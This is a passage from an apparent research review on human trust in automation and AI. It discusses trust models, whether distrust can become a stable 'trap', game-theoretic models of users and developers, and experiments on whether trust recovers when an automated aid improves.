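The assistant's capability is also unclear. It only scaled the player's mouse movements by a factor between 0.7 and 1.5, which helped some players and hindered others depending on their skill. Some of the persistent distrust was probably warranted. The assistant's setting changed after the fifth round, and players who had switched it off had no way to notice.

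In the model, reliance reveals a person's hidden state but doesn't directly affect the next state. Williams and colleagues argue that trust changes in response to the performance that results from relying on the assistant. But a player who does well alone learns something different from one who does equally well with help. Fitting separate probabilities for rounds with and without the assistant would be a fairly direct test of the loop, and their data already distinguish the two kinds of round.

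Their model predicted reliance better than the difference between trust and self-confidence did, scoring 0.72 against 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of the improvement may come from the model's 152 adjustable values, which make it much more flexible than the simple difference.

### Different rules for good and bad performance

A linear model responds in the same way to good and bad performance. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (October 2025) allows the responses to differ by switching between linear equations. One equation applies when a team of search robots is finding survivors faster than a benchmark based on its longer-run average, and another applies when the team is finding them more slowly. Other equations apply at the very ends of the trust scale and push trust back towards the middle.

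If performance stays constant, the same rule applies throughout the middle of the scale, and trust moves towards a single level or one end of the scale. The model can therefore describe trust that falls quickly and recovers slowly, but not trust that can stay at either of two levels under the same conditions. For the group labelled "pessimistic", predicted trust approaches its target level about four times as fast when performance is poor as when it is good. However, this group's fitted values are hard to interpret because better performance within either condition lowers predicted trust.

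The 51 participants controlled how widely the robots spread out, which affected the search, so trust, intervention and performance formed a loop. But participants who distrusted the robots still saw evidence of their performance, because the number of survivors found was always visible, even to someone who had stopped relying on the robots.

### Models that claim hysteresis or trust basins

Some models explicitly include the features that a trap needs. Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, compare trust to a piece of iron, which shows hysteresis when magnetised. In their model, met and unmet expectations play the role of the magnetic field. Trust moves between distrust and a level that matches the system's capability, and falls more easily than it rises. The longer it has stayed at either end, the more it resists change.

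The analogy captures hysteresis well, but the model is a diagram of a loop, with no equations or new data. It is supported by earlier studies, including one in which errors early in an interaction damaged trust more than later errors did. That finding also fits the Beta model, where early outcomes have more effect because the total count of outcomes is still small.

Unrein and colleagues also assume that the user has to keep working with the system. Trust can then recover as good performance accumulates, so distrust fades slowly instead of becoming permanent. Their model doesn't cover users who can stop using the system, the case where a trap matters most.

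In *Human-AI Coevolution Dynamics*, Zhou, Luo and Chen (2026) go further and claim to have found "trust basins" in data. They describe a conversation as a path through a space of emotion, relationship, memory and personality, and argue that these paths settle into stable regions. They tested this on 2,400 Chinese dialogues with about 14,700 turns. On a plot of trust against intimacy, the turns formed two dense regions. Average trust also rose during the conversations, while differences in trust between conversations shrank.

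This is weak evidence for basins of attraction. A dense region shows where conversations often are, but doesn't show that they return there after a disturbance. A mixture of warm and businesslike conversations would produce two dense regions even if no conversation ever moved from one to the other. The formal definition has a similar problem because it requires the slope of a "trust potential" to approach zero, which also happens at an unstable balance point, such as a light switch balanced halfway between on and off.

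The data are also only indirect evidence of people's trust in machines. Language software estimated the trust in each turn from the text, and the speakers did not report it themselves. The dialogues average only about six turns each and come from a collection introduced by *Long Time No See! Open-Domain Conversation with Long-Term Persona Memory* (2022), in which pairs of crowd-workers talked to each other while one of them played a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues also describe a basin of high trust, so even convincing evidence for it would not show whether a low-trust basin exists.

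The table compares these models with Gao and Lee's, which does allow a trap.

| Model | What changes trust | Does the evidence depend on reliance? | Stable levels under constant conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray's time series | Previous trust, output and faults | Not directly | One |
| Beta model | Tally of successes and failures | No | One per person |
| Williams and colleagues' Markov model | Changes in performance and the assistant's setting | In the game, but not in the equations | One long-run distribution |
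| Switched linear model | Recent performance compared with a benchmark | No | One |
| Unrein and colleagues' hysteresis loop | Met and unmet expectations | No, because use is compulsory | Two drawn, but no equations |
| Zhou and colleagues' trust basins | Course of the conversation | Not modelled | Several claimed, but not demonstrated |
| Gao and Lee's model | Belief about capability | Yes, for mode-dependent automation | One or two without noise |

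## Can other people's behaviour hold trust down?

Other people's behaviour can keep trust low even in someone who reasons well about their own observations. The models so far have one person deciding whether to use an automated system whose capability doesn't depend on that decision. In practice, a company that sells automation chooses how much to spend on making it safe, and may spend less if customers stay away. Operators also listen to their colleagues, and may distrust a controller they have never run.

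### Users who refuse and developers who cut corners

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model users and AI developers with evolutionary game theory, which follows how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing well. Its standard equation, the replicator equation, makes a strategy's share of the population grow when it earns more than the population's average:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*)

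Here *x* is the share of people using the strategy, *f* is its payoff and *f̄* is the average payoff. A strategy that nobody uses can't spread, because there is nobody to copy.

In the simplest part of the game, users either adopt an AI system or refuse it, and developers make it either safe or unsafe. A safe system gives its user a benefit *b*, and an unsafe one gives *μb*, where a negative *μ* means that the system does harm. Developers earn 4 points when a user adopts their system. Safety costs them *c* whether or not anybody adopts it, while the penalty *v* falls only on unsafe systems that somebody has adopted. If *x* is the share of users who adopt and *y* is the share of developers who build safely, the equations are

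d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)*b*[*y* + (1 − *y*)*μ*]

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(*vx* − *c*).

Adoption and safe development each spread when the other is common enough. With *b* = 4, *μ* = −0.2, *c* = 0.5 and *v* = 1, all values that Bashir and colleagues use, adoption spreads when more than one in six developers builds safely, and safe development spreads when more than half of users adopt.

If nobody adopts and every system is unsafe, the state is stable because neither side has a reason to change. A user who adopted would lose 0.8 points, and a developer who switched to safe development would lose 0.5 points and sell nothing. The state in which everybody adopts and every system is safe is also stable, because a user who refused would give up 4 points, and a developer who cut corners would save 0.5 points but incur a penalty of 1.

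The starting point determines which steady state the two populations reach. If 30% of users adopt at first, they reach the safe state only if at least about 25% of developers start out safe. The required share is about 38% if only 10% of users adopt at first, and about 10% if 70% do. These figures assume that users and developers copy each other equally fast.

A larger penalty makes the bad state easier to leave but doesn't remove it. With *v* = 5, safe development spreads once a tenth of users adopt. But when nobody adopts, no developer is penalised, however large the penalty. If developers were penalised for every unsafe system, adopted or not, safe development would spread from any starting point whenever *v* exceeded *c*, and the bad state would disappear.

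### Users who check

Bashir and colleagues define trust as checking less often on a partner, which is a behaviour rather than an attitude. Each check reduces the user's payoff by *ε*. A low checking rate doesn't by itself show trust, because a user who always refuses to use the system never checks either. Researchers would have to look at adoption too.

The full game lasts ten rounds and gives users five strategies. The first two are always adopting and always refusing. The third is tit-for-tat, in which the user adopts in the first round, checks every round, and afterwards adopts only if the developer was safe in the previous round. The fourth starts as tit-for-tat, but after three safe rounds in a row the user adopts unconditionally and checks only a quarter of the time. The fifth also starts as tit-for-tat, but after three unsafe rounds in a row the user stops adopting and checks only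 a quarter of the time. In the last two strategies, the user returns to tit-for-tat if a check contradicts their expectation.

The table shows average payoffs per round when each check costs 0.1 and the penalty is 1.

| User's strategy | User, safe system | User, unsafe system | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
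| Tit-for-tat | 3.90 | −0.18 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Relax after safe rounds | 3.95 | −0.18 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Give up after unsafe rounds | 3.90 | −0.13 | 3.5 | 0.3 |

Users who check give developers a strong reason to build safely, because they abandon an unsafe system after one round out of ten. If 14% of users check and everyone else refuses to adopt, developers already do better by building safely than unsafely. If no users check, half of all users would have to adopt for safe development to be the better choice.

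Easy checks also make it less risky to try a system when most systems are unsafe. If each check lowers a user's payoff by 0.1, tit-for-tat does better than refusing once about 4% of developers are safe, whereas always adopting does better than refusing only once 17% are safe. If each check lowers the payoff by 1, the threshold for tit-for-tat rises to 26%, so users would do better to adopt without checking.

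But when every system is unsafe, users who check still do slightly worse than users who refuse. Checking therefore can't remove the no-adoption state, though it makes it easier to leave. Bashir and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their mathematical analysis. They find three simple long-run outcomes, which depend on whether unsafe systems harm their users and whether the penalty exceeds the cost of safety:

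| | Penalty below cost of safety | Penalty above cost of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems still benefit users (*μ* > 0) | Unsafe and widely adopted | Safe and widely adopted |
| Unsafe systems harm users (*μ* < 0) | No adoption, unsafe development | Either no adoption with unsafe development, or safe and widely adopted |

History matters only in the bottom-right cell. The cost of checking doesn't appear in any of these conditions, but it strongly affects which outcome the populations reach and how they get there.

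Bashir and colleagues ran their main simulations in the bottom left-hand cell, with a penalty of only 0.1. All strategies started equally common. When the cost of a check was low, developers soon all built safely, and most users adopted the strategy of giving up after unsafe rounds. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. Users stopped checking while systems were safe, developers then began building unsafe systems, and users who checked became common again. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

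The good result when checks barely reduce users' payoffs probably would not last. With such a small penalty, developers build safely only while at least about 11% of users check. If checking reduces payoffs at all, users who skip it always do slightly better, so the checkers should slowly disappear, and safe development would disappear with them. The simulation may have shown a long pause before that happened.

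Bashir and colleagues got more durable results from a simulation in which 100 users and 100 developers learned from their own payoffs, choosing a strategy at random 1% of the time. When each check deducted 2 points from a user's payoff, half the benefit of a safe system, developers stopped building safe systems and users stopped adopting. When the learners chose at random 10% of the time instead, 56% of developers still built safe systems at the same deduction. With faster learning, a smaller deduction was enough to cause the collapse, because users stopped checking sooner.

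### Warranted distrust that leaves everyone worse off

Distrust is warranted in the no-adoption state because every system on offer is unsafe, and a user who adopted one would be worse off. But users get 0 points when they could get 4, and developers get 0 when they could get 3.5.

The systems don't yet deserve more trust, so this isn't a low-trust trap. A user who tried them for a week would find them unsafe, which would confirm the distrust.

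Low trust persists here because developers have no reason to make a system safer until somebody adopts it, not because users lack information. Users who check can see whether a system is safe even when they aren't using it, as with mode-independent automation, so they would notice an improvement.

How well the game describes a real market depends partly on how developers respond when users refuse to adopt. Bashir and colleagues treat all users alike and all developers alike, and pair them at random. A real developer with no customers might improve its product to win some, especially if it could show buyers an independent test before they committed. The game doesn't include this option. A developer gains nothing from safety until users adopt, and users can learn about it only through checks that reduce their payoff.

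### Trust between buyers and sellers

Earlier trust games show when this kind of history dependence appears. *Coevolution of trustful buyers and cooperative sellers in the trust game* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2011) studies online marketplaces where a buyer pays in advance and the seller then decides whether to ship. If the seller ships, both gain *r*, a number between 0 and 1. If the seller cheats, the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. If the buyer doesn't buy, both get nothing. In a single sale between strangers, the seller always gains more by cheating, so a sensible buyer doesn't buy.

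Masuda and Nakamura then gave each seller a good or bad reputation that every buyer could see. This made honest trade stable under fairly generous conditions, but a second equilibrium, in which buyers don't buy and sellers cheat, could exist alongside it.

This is because reputation rewards honesty only when buyers act on it, as their payoff formulas show. Suppose *r* is 0.6, and buyers give the wrong rating 5% of the time and fail to follow their own strategy equally often. If every buyer prefers sellers with a good reputation, an honest seller earns 0.30 per encounter and a cheat earns about 0.05. If every buyer tries to avoid buying, sellers earn only when someone buys by mistake, which gives an honest seller 0.03 and a cheat 0.05.

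Reputations also change only after a sale, so a seller who becomes honest can't improve a bad reputation until somebody buys, just as nobody can see that a repaired pump controller works until it is used. Masuda and Nakamura found that honest trade can survive even if many buyers ignore reputations. Similarly, in Bashir and colleagues' game, a minority of users who check can keep developers behaving safely.

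Other trust games have no second stable state. In *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Lim and Masuda, 2023), groups of investors decide whether to trust groups of trustees, and an institution can pay trustees for being trustworthy. From every starting point, investment dies out if neither side is paid, whereas a large enough payment to trustworthy trustees leads all investors to invest and all trustees to be trustworthy. When the two groups are the same size and each investment adds the same amount, that payment must exceed 1 − *r*, which is what a trustee gains by cheating one investor. Smaller payments lead to a steady mixture of strategies or to endless cycles, depending on how the value of investments adds up.

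The difference is when the incentive applies. Lim and Masuda's institution rewards a trustworthy trustee even if nobody invests, so trustworthiness can spread before trust does. The penalty in Bashir and colleagues' model and the reputations in Masuda and Nakamura's model have little or no effect until somebody adopts or buys.

### What colleagues think

Operators' opinions of a pump controller can affect whether a new operator tries it, even though they don't change how well it works. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists it as a consistent finding of trust research that a person's trust in automation influences, and is influenced by, other people who might use it. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a study of groups riding in a Tesla, places this influence early in Lee and See's loop, where riders interpret events together and form beliefs about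 the car.

To include colleagues in the simple feedback model, suppose that half of the prior impression *m*, towards which trust drifts during manual work, comes from the controller's fixed reputation, 0.2, and half from colleagues' current trust. The other values are the same as in the worked example.

A crew of similar operators then has two stable levels of trust, about 0.23 and 0.89. A newcomer who joins the trusting crew with trust of 0.2 ends up at 0.89, because colleagues' opinion raises the impression to about 0.55 and the low state disappears for that person. The same newcomer, using the same controller, would stay at about 0.23 in the distrustful crew.

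Listening to colleagues can also raise trust. A crew that shares its opinions climbs to the high state once its average trust reaches about 0.44, compared with 0.55 for an operator working alone. When one member learns something good about the controller, the others' impressions improve too. If colleagues' current opinions make up more than about 70% of the impression, the crew's low state disappears, because little remains to pull everyone's trust back down. The most persistent distrust therefore comes from a fixed bad reputation, such as an old story that people keep repeating whatever the current crew thinks.

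#### When operators share evidence

Colleagues can also share results, which should help someone who has stopped using a system and can no longer see how it performs. Gao and Lee tested a version of this in *Effect of Shared Information on Trust and Reliance* (2006), in which 24 engineering students forecast demand for a product over 75 trials. In each trial, a student made a forecast, chose one of two computer models, saw its forecast and then gave a final answer. One model used outside factors that drive demand and the other used past demand. After each trial, half the students also saw the forecast from a model chosen by "another user", who was really a program that alternated between the two models.

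Sharing didn't significantly affect trust, the accuracy of students' final forecasts or how often they chose the better model, which was 65.5% of the time overall. But students who saw the shared forecasts followed their own chosen model less, mainly in the first half of the experiment, when demand was changing sharply. In debriefings, students said the bad forecasts had shown them how wrong the models could be, even though they had also seen good forecasts.

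The students usually chose the better model, so when the other user's choice differed from theirs, it was usually the worse one. As a result, the students often saw bad forecasts. Gao and Lee conclude that sharing may help people who trust automation too much but not people who trust it too little. They warn that one poor performance could start a cycle of falling trust and reliance.

Every student saw a model's forecast on every trial, so the experiment didn't test whether sharing helps an operator who is cut off from the evidence. An operator who never uses a good controller would see mostly successes in a colleague's log, so sharing might still raise their trust. But the result is a reason to doubt that extra information will always raise trust, because people may give more weight to the failures in it.

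In the same experiment, early history may have affected trust. Students rated their trust in the outside-factors model at 4.9 out of 10 if it had failed first and 6.6 if the other model had. Both models were equally reliable over the whole experiment. Each student completed the task in about two hours, so the gap might have faded with more trials.

#### When teams don't converge

Renata and Lee point out in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* that researchers usually assume team members' trust in automation converges, but base this on studies that last only hours or days. In 2026 they simulated teams whose members talk to one another, take turns and have their own experiences with the automation. Members' trust did not converge over time, which agreed with data from human subjects. Renata and Lee are particularly concerned about this for long missions such as deep-space exploration.

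They call such behaviour contingent, meaning that small early disturbances can lead to different endpoints. A low-trust trap would have this effect, since two people who start on opposite sides of the unstable level move apart. But contingent behaviour doesn't require two stable levels. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between none and all. The outcome depends on early luck, and the share doesn't tend to return to any particular level after a disturbance. Team members' trust could drift apart for similar reasons if each member keeps giving new evidence about the automation less weight than old evidence.

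### Networks with two levels of confidence

The network model of da Gama Batista and colleagues does have separate levels to which confidence tends to return. Its members, which might be people, firms or banks, trust one another rather than a machine. How trustworthy a member seems depends on a fixed personal value, how trustworthy its partners seem, and, to represent panic, whether its own standing has just fallen. Members form ties more readily when overall confidence is high, and more ties raise confidence further.

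Over a wide range of settings, the network can be either dense with high confidence or sparse with low confidence. To test for hysteresis, da Gama Batista and colleagues slowly lowered every member's personal value and then raised it again. The dense network fell apart when the value reached about −1 and didn't form again until the value rose back to about 0. Between those values, the network could stay in the low-confidence state even though the same members could have supported the high-confidence one. In single runs of a small network, confidence collapsed abruptly and returned gradually.

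Their calculations also produced a "wary society", in which members stay connected but distrust one another. These members resemble the students who distrusted AI systems but kept using them.

In the model, confidence can settle at two levels because there is a limit on how much of it partners can pass on. A small rise among partners produces a larger rise in the next round when confidence is near zero, but adds hardly anything when confidence is already high, so confidence settles there. Without the limit, it would grow or shrink for ever instead of settling at a second level.

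This model is only an analogy for trust in automation. A bank becomes less sound when others refuse to lend to it, so distrust of a bank can be partly self-fulfilling. In this respect, the bank is more like the developer who cuts corners when nobody adopts the system than the pump controller, which performs the same whatever operators think.

### A vicious circle with only one steady state

A self-reinforcing process doesn't have to produce a trap. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models public trust in governments' AI systems together with controversy over those systems. Each person's trust depends on other people's opinions, their own underlying attitude and the current level of controversy. Controversy depends on a background rate, past controversy and the level of public attention.

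For a public whose members are all alike, trust changes according to

*T*(*t* + 1) = *aT*(*t*) + (1 − *a*)*T*₀ − *bS*(*t*),

where *T*₀ is underlying trust, *S* is controversy, *a* is how strongly people follow one another and *b* is how much controversy lowers trust. The self-reinforcing part is in the rule for controversy. Each period, a share *γ* of remembered controversy carries over, and current controversy adds *β* times its own size. Leaving aside the small effect of trust on controversy, a scandal that raises controversy above its usual level by one unit still raises it by *γ* + *β* units a period later.

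If *γ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.4, the extra controversy falls by 10% each period and halves in about seven periods. Trust drops and then returns to its earlier level. If *β* is 0.6 instead, the extra controversy grows by 10% each period and never settles. The boundary between these two outcomes is at *γ* + *β* ≈ 1, and in simulations with *γ* = 0.5, Lai and colleagues found it at *β* ≈ 0.50. Neither side of the boundary has a second level where trust could settle.

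The feedback does lower the single steady level of trust. Suppose underlying trust is 1 on the model's scale from 0 to 2, the background rate of controversy is 0.1, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.05. If controversy didn't feed on itself, trust would settle at 0.95. With *β* = 0.4 it settles at 0.75, and with *β* = 0.45 at 0.50. At *β* = 0.45, a public could stay distrustful for decades, but one that started out enthusiastic would also end up at 0.50. If *β* then fell back to 0.4, trust would recover to 0.75 without any other change.

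Lai and colleagues assume that higher trust brings more attention and so more controversy, which tends to correct changes in trust rather than amplify them. The opposite assumption, that distrustful people find more to complain about, is also reasonable. Suppose each unit of lost trust adds 0.05 units of controversy per period, with *β* = 0.4 and the other values as before. A drop of 0.3 in underlying trust then lowers steady trust by 0.4, because the added controversy reduces trust further. Restoring underlying trust raises steady trust by the same 0.4, so this feedback makes the decline larger but not permanent.

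Because the equations are linear, the ratio of each further fall in trust to the one before is the same wherever trust starts. If the ratio is below one, the falls add up to a finite amount and trust has one steady level, but if it is above one, they keep growing. Two stable levels require feedback that is strong in the middle of the range and weak at both ends, and the slope condition expresses the same requirement for a single operator. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model leaves out tipping and hysteresis, and they think real trust probably has both.

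Their simulations also included ten people split into two groups that mostly listened to their own members. The groups settled at average trust levels about 0.11 apart, compared with 0.01 in a randomly connected network. The gap lasted because the groups had different underlying attitudes and seldom heard from each other. After a sudden burst of controversy disturbed both groups, each returned to its own level. In a survey, the group with lower trust could easily look trapped there, but each of its members had only one steady trust level.

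## Does trust recover in experiments when the automation improves?

The best-known evidence that trust fails to recover comes from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with the simulated juice plant. There were 13 trials between the two pump faults and 20 more after the second. According to Lee and See, trust didn't fully recover, perhaps because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how the automation performed.

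Other researchers cite the same experiment as one in which trust recovered shortly after each fault, and Lee and See themselves write that trust recovers after a temporary fault. Both readings could be right if trust rose quickly at first but stopped below its original level, or if it was still rising when the experiment ended.

Operators may also not have stopped watching the pump at all. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) note in a US Army report, *A Framework of Automation Use*, that Lee and Moray's participants rarely changed between manual and automatic control within a session, even after a fault. If so, operators who had the pump on automatic mostly kept watching it, and the incomplete recovery of their trust needs another explanation.

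Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found a stronger sign that operators can get stuck in manual control. Operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances affected manual control. The rest continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. In the worked example of Gao and Lee's model, an operator returns to the automation once their own capability drops far enough, but most of these operators didn't. They may have thought the automation couldn't cope with the disturbance either, so their behaviour doesn't necessarily reflect lingering distrust from an earlier fault.

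### Recovery after a short failure

Trust can recover fully after a brief failure. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people make three motorway drives of about 15 minutes in a simulator with a self-driving system. During the third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Drivers rated their trust aloud eight times per drive. In both cases, trust dropped immediately and returned to its earlier level over time. Drivers watched the road more as soon as a failure began and less as soon as it ended.

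These drivers had already completed two drives with the system, and if there was an unstable level of trust, 40 seconds of bad driving may have been too little to push them below it. The full recovery of their trust therefore rules out a low-trust trap only for disturbances of about this size.

In *When Robots Say No* (2025), average trust among 19 people fell from 8.11 to 4.26 after a robot did something to break it. Four ratings later it was back to 6.21, a recovery of about half the loss. Another 19 people, who received an explanation from the robot, regained nearly all of the trust they had lost. Without the explanation, trust was still well below its starting level when the experiment ended, but it could have been recovering slowly. If half of the remaining gap closes every four ratings, three-quarters of the loss would be recovered after eight.

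Riley's experiments, described by MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, come close to showing the prompt return to recovered automation that Gao and Lee mention. Students sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target, and could hand the sorting to automation. Only 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% under a high workload, but use didn't fall after the automation failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout its failure. Because the students' use never dropped, the experiment can't show how quickly it would have come back.

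### An aid that gradually improves

Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) studied an automated aid that improved step by step instead of breaking down and being repaired. Their participants played geologists who judged soil acidity from pictures made of blue and orange squares. One colour covered 51% of each picture and the other 49%, and participants had to decide which covered more. On every trial, the aid gave its recommendation before the picture appeared for 1.2 seconds. The participant answered with the recommendation still on the screen.

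After 25 practice trials without the aid, participants completed 300 trials in six blocks of 50. For 53 people the aid's reliability rose by ten percentage points per block, from 50% to 100%, and for 45 it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants were told that each block took place at a new site and that the aid's accuracy could vary between sites. They rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100 after every ten trials, but never learned whether they or the aid had been right.

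Trust fell in both groups. With the deteriorating aid, it rose slightly during the error-free first block and then declined after a delay. With the improving aid, it fell more or less steadily and didn't rise even in the final block, when every recommendation was correct. Yet this group's answers became more accurate as the aid improved.

In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was 70% reliable. Its reliability reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there for the last two. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust rises as automation improves only if the automation is reasonably good to begin with.

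That conclusion is plausible, but the two improving groups differed in more than their starting point. The second group received correct advice on 270 of the 300 trials and the first on 225. Rittenberg and colleagues recruited the second group later rather than assigning people to groups at random. The second group also had lower trust in the first block than the group with the 50% aid, so its trust had more room to rise.

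In the second experiment too, trust did not match how well participants used the aid. Their trust rose, but there was still plenty of disuse. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% throughout, although anyone who always followed the aid in the last three blocks would have got every answer right, so participants must have gone against correct advice on at least 15% of those trials.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) points to the same problem in a different task. In an experiment with 127 people, operators used a diagnostic aid less efficiently as it became more useful.

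#### What could participants know about the aid?

Without feedback, Rittenberg and colleagues' participants could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with them. If a person alone is right with probability *p*, the aid is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

For someone who is right 80% of the time, agreement with the aid rises from 50% to 80% as the aid goes from 50% to 100% reliable. For someone who is right 60% of the time, it rises only from 50% to 60%, which is hard to notice over 300 trials. This may help explain why trust followed reliability more closely in people with higher self-confidence, if those people were also better at the task.

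A person who learns from agreement can lose trust in an improving aid without being in a trap. Suppose someone who is right 80% of the time starts with trust of 0.65. Each agreement moves trust 0.3% of the way to 1, and each disagreement moves it 0.6% of the way to 0, so failures count double. On average, trust changes as follows:

| Aid's reliability | Trust at the start | Later course | Trust after 300 trials |
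|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 100% | 0.65 | Falls to 0.53 after four blocks | 0.56 |
| Falls from 100% to 50% | 0.65 | Still 0.65 after one block | 0.51 |
| Rises from 70% to 100% by the fourth block | 0.65 | Falls to 0.59 after three blocks | 0.62 |

With a perfect aid, this person's trust would settle at 0.67 from any starting point, so there is no second stable level. The invented values reproduce the general pattern, except that real trust in the first group kept falling in the last two blocks.

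### Trust stays flat while reliance moves

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) repeated the task, but participants answered on their own first, then saw the aid's recommendation and could change their answer. This gave a direct measure of reliance, the proportion of disagreements with the aid in which the participant switched to its answer. The researchers recruited 139 people online and excluded those whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, which left 40 in each group.

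This time trust didn't change significantly in either group. The earlier finding that trust fell as the aid improved may therefore not generalize, though trust didn't rise in either experiment when the aid started at 50%.

Reliance rose by about two percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about three with the deteriorating one. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.15 and 0.05), but the difference between the two groups' trends was (*p* < 0.001). Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change without a change in trust.

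Participants could have produced this pattern without noticing that the aid had changed. Suppose someone working alone is right 70% of the time. When the aid disagrees, they switch to its answer 30% of the time if their first answer was right and 45% of the time if it was wrong, because they feel less sure of wrong answers. With an aid that is right half the time, their first answer is right in 70% of disagreements, so they switch in about 35% of them. With a perfect aid, their first answer is wrong in every disagreement, so they switch in 45%. Switching therefore rises by about two percentage points per block, although the person follows the same rule throughout.

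The accuracy of final answers followed reliability much more strongly, but this too can happen without any change in behaviour. Someone who is right 70% of the time without help, and who follows the aid in half of all disagreements, gets 60% of final answers right with an aid that is right 50% of the time and 85% with a perfect one. Accuracy therefore shows that people were using the advice, but it is little evidence of whether they used it more as it improved.

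### Why this isn't a simple trap

Unlike the pump operator, the participants in these experiments couldn't switch off the aid. They saw its advice on all 300 trials, so those who ignored it had the same chance to notice an improvement as those who followed it.

They also kept using the aid. In the first experiment, participants with the improving aid reported less and less trust in it while their own answers got better, which would have been hard if they were ignoring its advice. A lack of contact with the aid therefore doesn't explain why their trust stayed low.

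Lee and See cite a 1998 experiment in which an initially unreliable system earned less trust and reliance even after it improved. They suggest that the loop between trust and reliance might be the cause. The colour experiments show that trust can also fail to follow an improvement where that loop can't operate, so low trust after an improvement doesn't by itself show that the loop is operating. These experiments don't rule out a low-trust trap with a pump controller, because operators can stop using the controller altogether.

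### Does feedback restore trust?

Perhaps trust didn't follow reliability because participants weren't told whether they or the aid was right. Holland and Neyedli (2025) tested this in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* by showing another 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Trust again didn't change measurably from block to block in either group, although the researchers had expected it to follow the aid's reliability.

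The group that started with a perfect aid reported more trust throughout, even in the last block, when its aid was no better than a coin toss and the other group's was perfect. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that history affects trust, and it appeared even though everyone had the information they needed.

The difference may be less certain than the published test suggests. Holland and Neyedli report 452 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations behind the test, but the two groups had only 80 people in total, and ratings from the same person are not independent. If each person had given the same rating in all six blocks, a corrected test would give a *p*-value of about 0.03 instead of one below 0.001. The difference would probably still be statistically significant, but it needs replication.

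A strong first impression is one possible explanation. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), people rated an intelligent system eight times during a session, once every five trials. One participant noticed that its accuracy "got much better towards the end, but by then I distrusted the system's" outputs, because the earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous". A single comment can't show how common this reaction is, but this participant already knew the system had improved, so more information wouldn't necessarily have restored their trust.

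Correct advice may also do little to raise people's trust in an aid when they didn't need the advice. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen before. They answered alone, received advice, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. Correct advice raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong. If someone is right 70% of the time, most of an aid's correct advice only confirms their own answer, so even a perfect aid has relatively few chances to raise their trust by much.

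### Rejecting an aid known to be better

Some people turn down an aid even after learning that it outperforms them. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues in which college students completed 200 trials and then learned that their aid had made half as many errors as they had. Given the choice, 67% ignored the aid's decisions.

Dzindolet and others had found much the same in their studies. Students saw about 200 slides of army terrain for three-quarters of a second each and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. They saw the decision of a "contrast detector" only after answering. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's on ten randomly chosen trials, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct decision. Among students who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose their own decisions.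 Nearly a quarter of participants in one of the experiments said they made their choice because they trusted the detector less than themselves.

These students had enough information, so a lack of it can't be the only cause of disuse. But very little money was at stake. If a student was wrong on 20% of trials and the detector on 10%, choosing the detector would have earned the student one extra coupon on average. Some students may also have preferred to be paid for their own work.

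Gao and Lee's model can also produce this refusal without a trap. In the model, an operator working by hand switches to the automation only when trust exceeds self-confidence by more than 0.27. When trust and self-confidence match the feedback, an aid that halves a person's error rate can create a gap that large only if the person is wrong on more than 54% of trials, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Under these conditions, the model predicts that every student in the experiment by Moes and colleagues would refuse the aid. Gao and Lee chose the threshold for a different task, so this isn't a test of their model, but it shows how reluctance to change from one's current way of working can look like distrust.

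The timing of the advice may also matter. In a related study, Dzindolet and others showed students the detector's decision before they answered. These students made errors on 27% of trials when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right, so they relied on it too much more often than they relied on it too little. The difference from the other studies is hard to interpret because this study measured errors slide by slide, while the others measured a single choice at the end. Still, it's a reason for caution in comparing Rittenberg and colleagues' experiments, where the advice came first, with the 2024 follow-up, where it came second.

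Comparisons of accuracy sometimes persuade people. Liang, Sloane and colleagues ran three experiments, reported in *Adapting to the algorithm*, in which people learned how accurate an algorithm was and used training and summary feedback to assess their own skill. Participants ignored the algorithm when the task was easier and relied on it when the task was harder. This is a sensible use of the information, but a single all-or-nothing decision like the coupon choice would not reveal this pattern.

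### Beliefs that don't move

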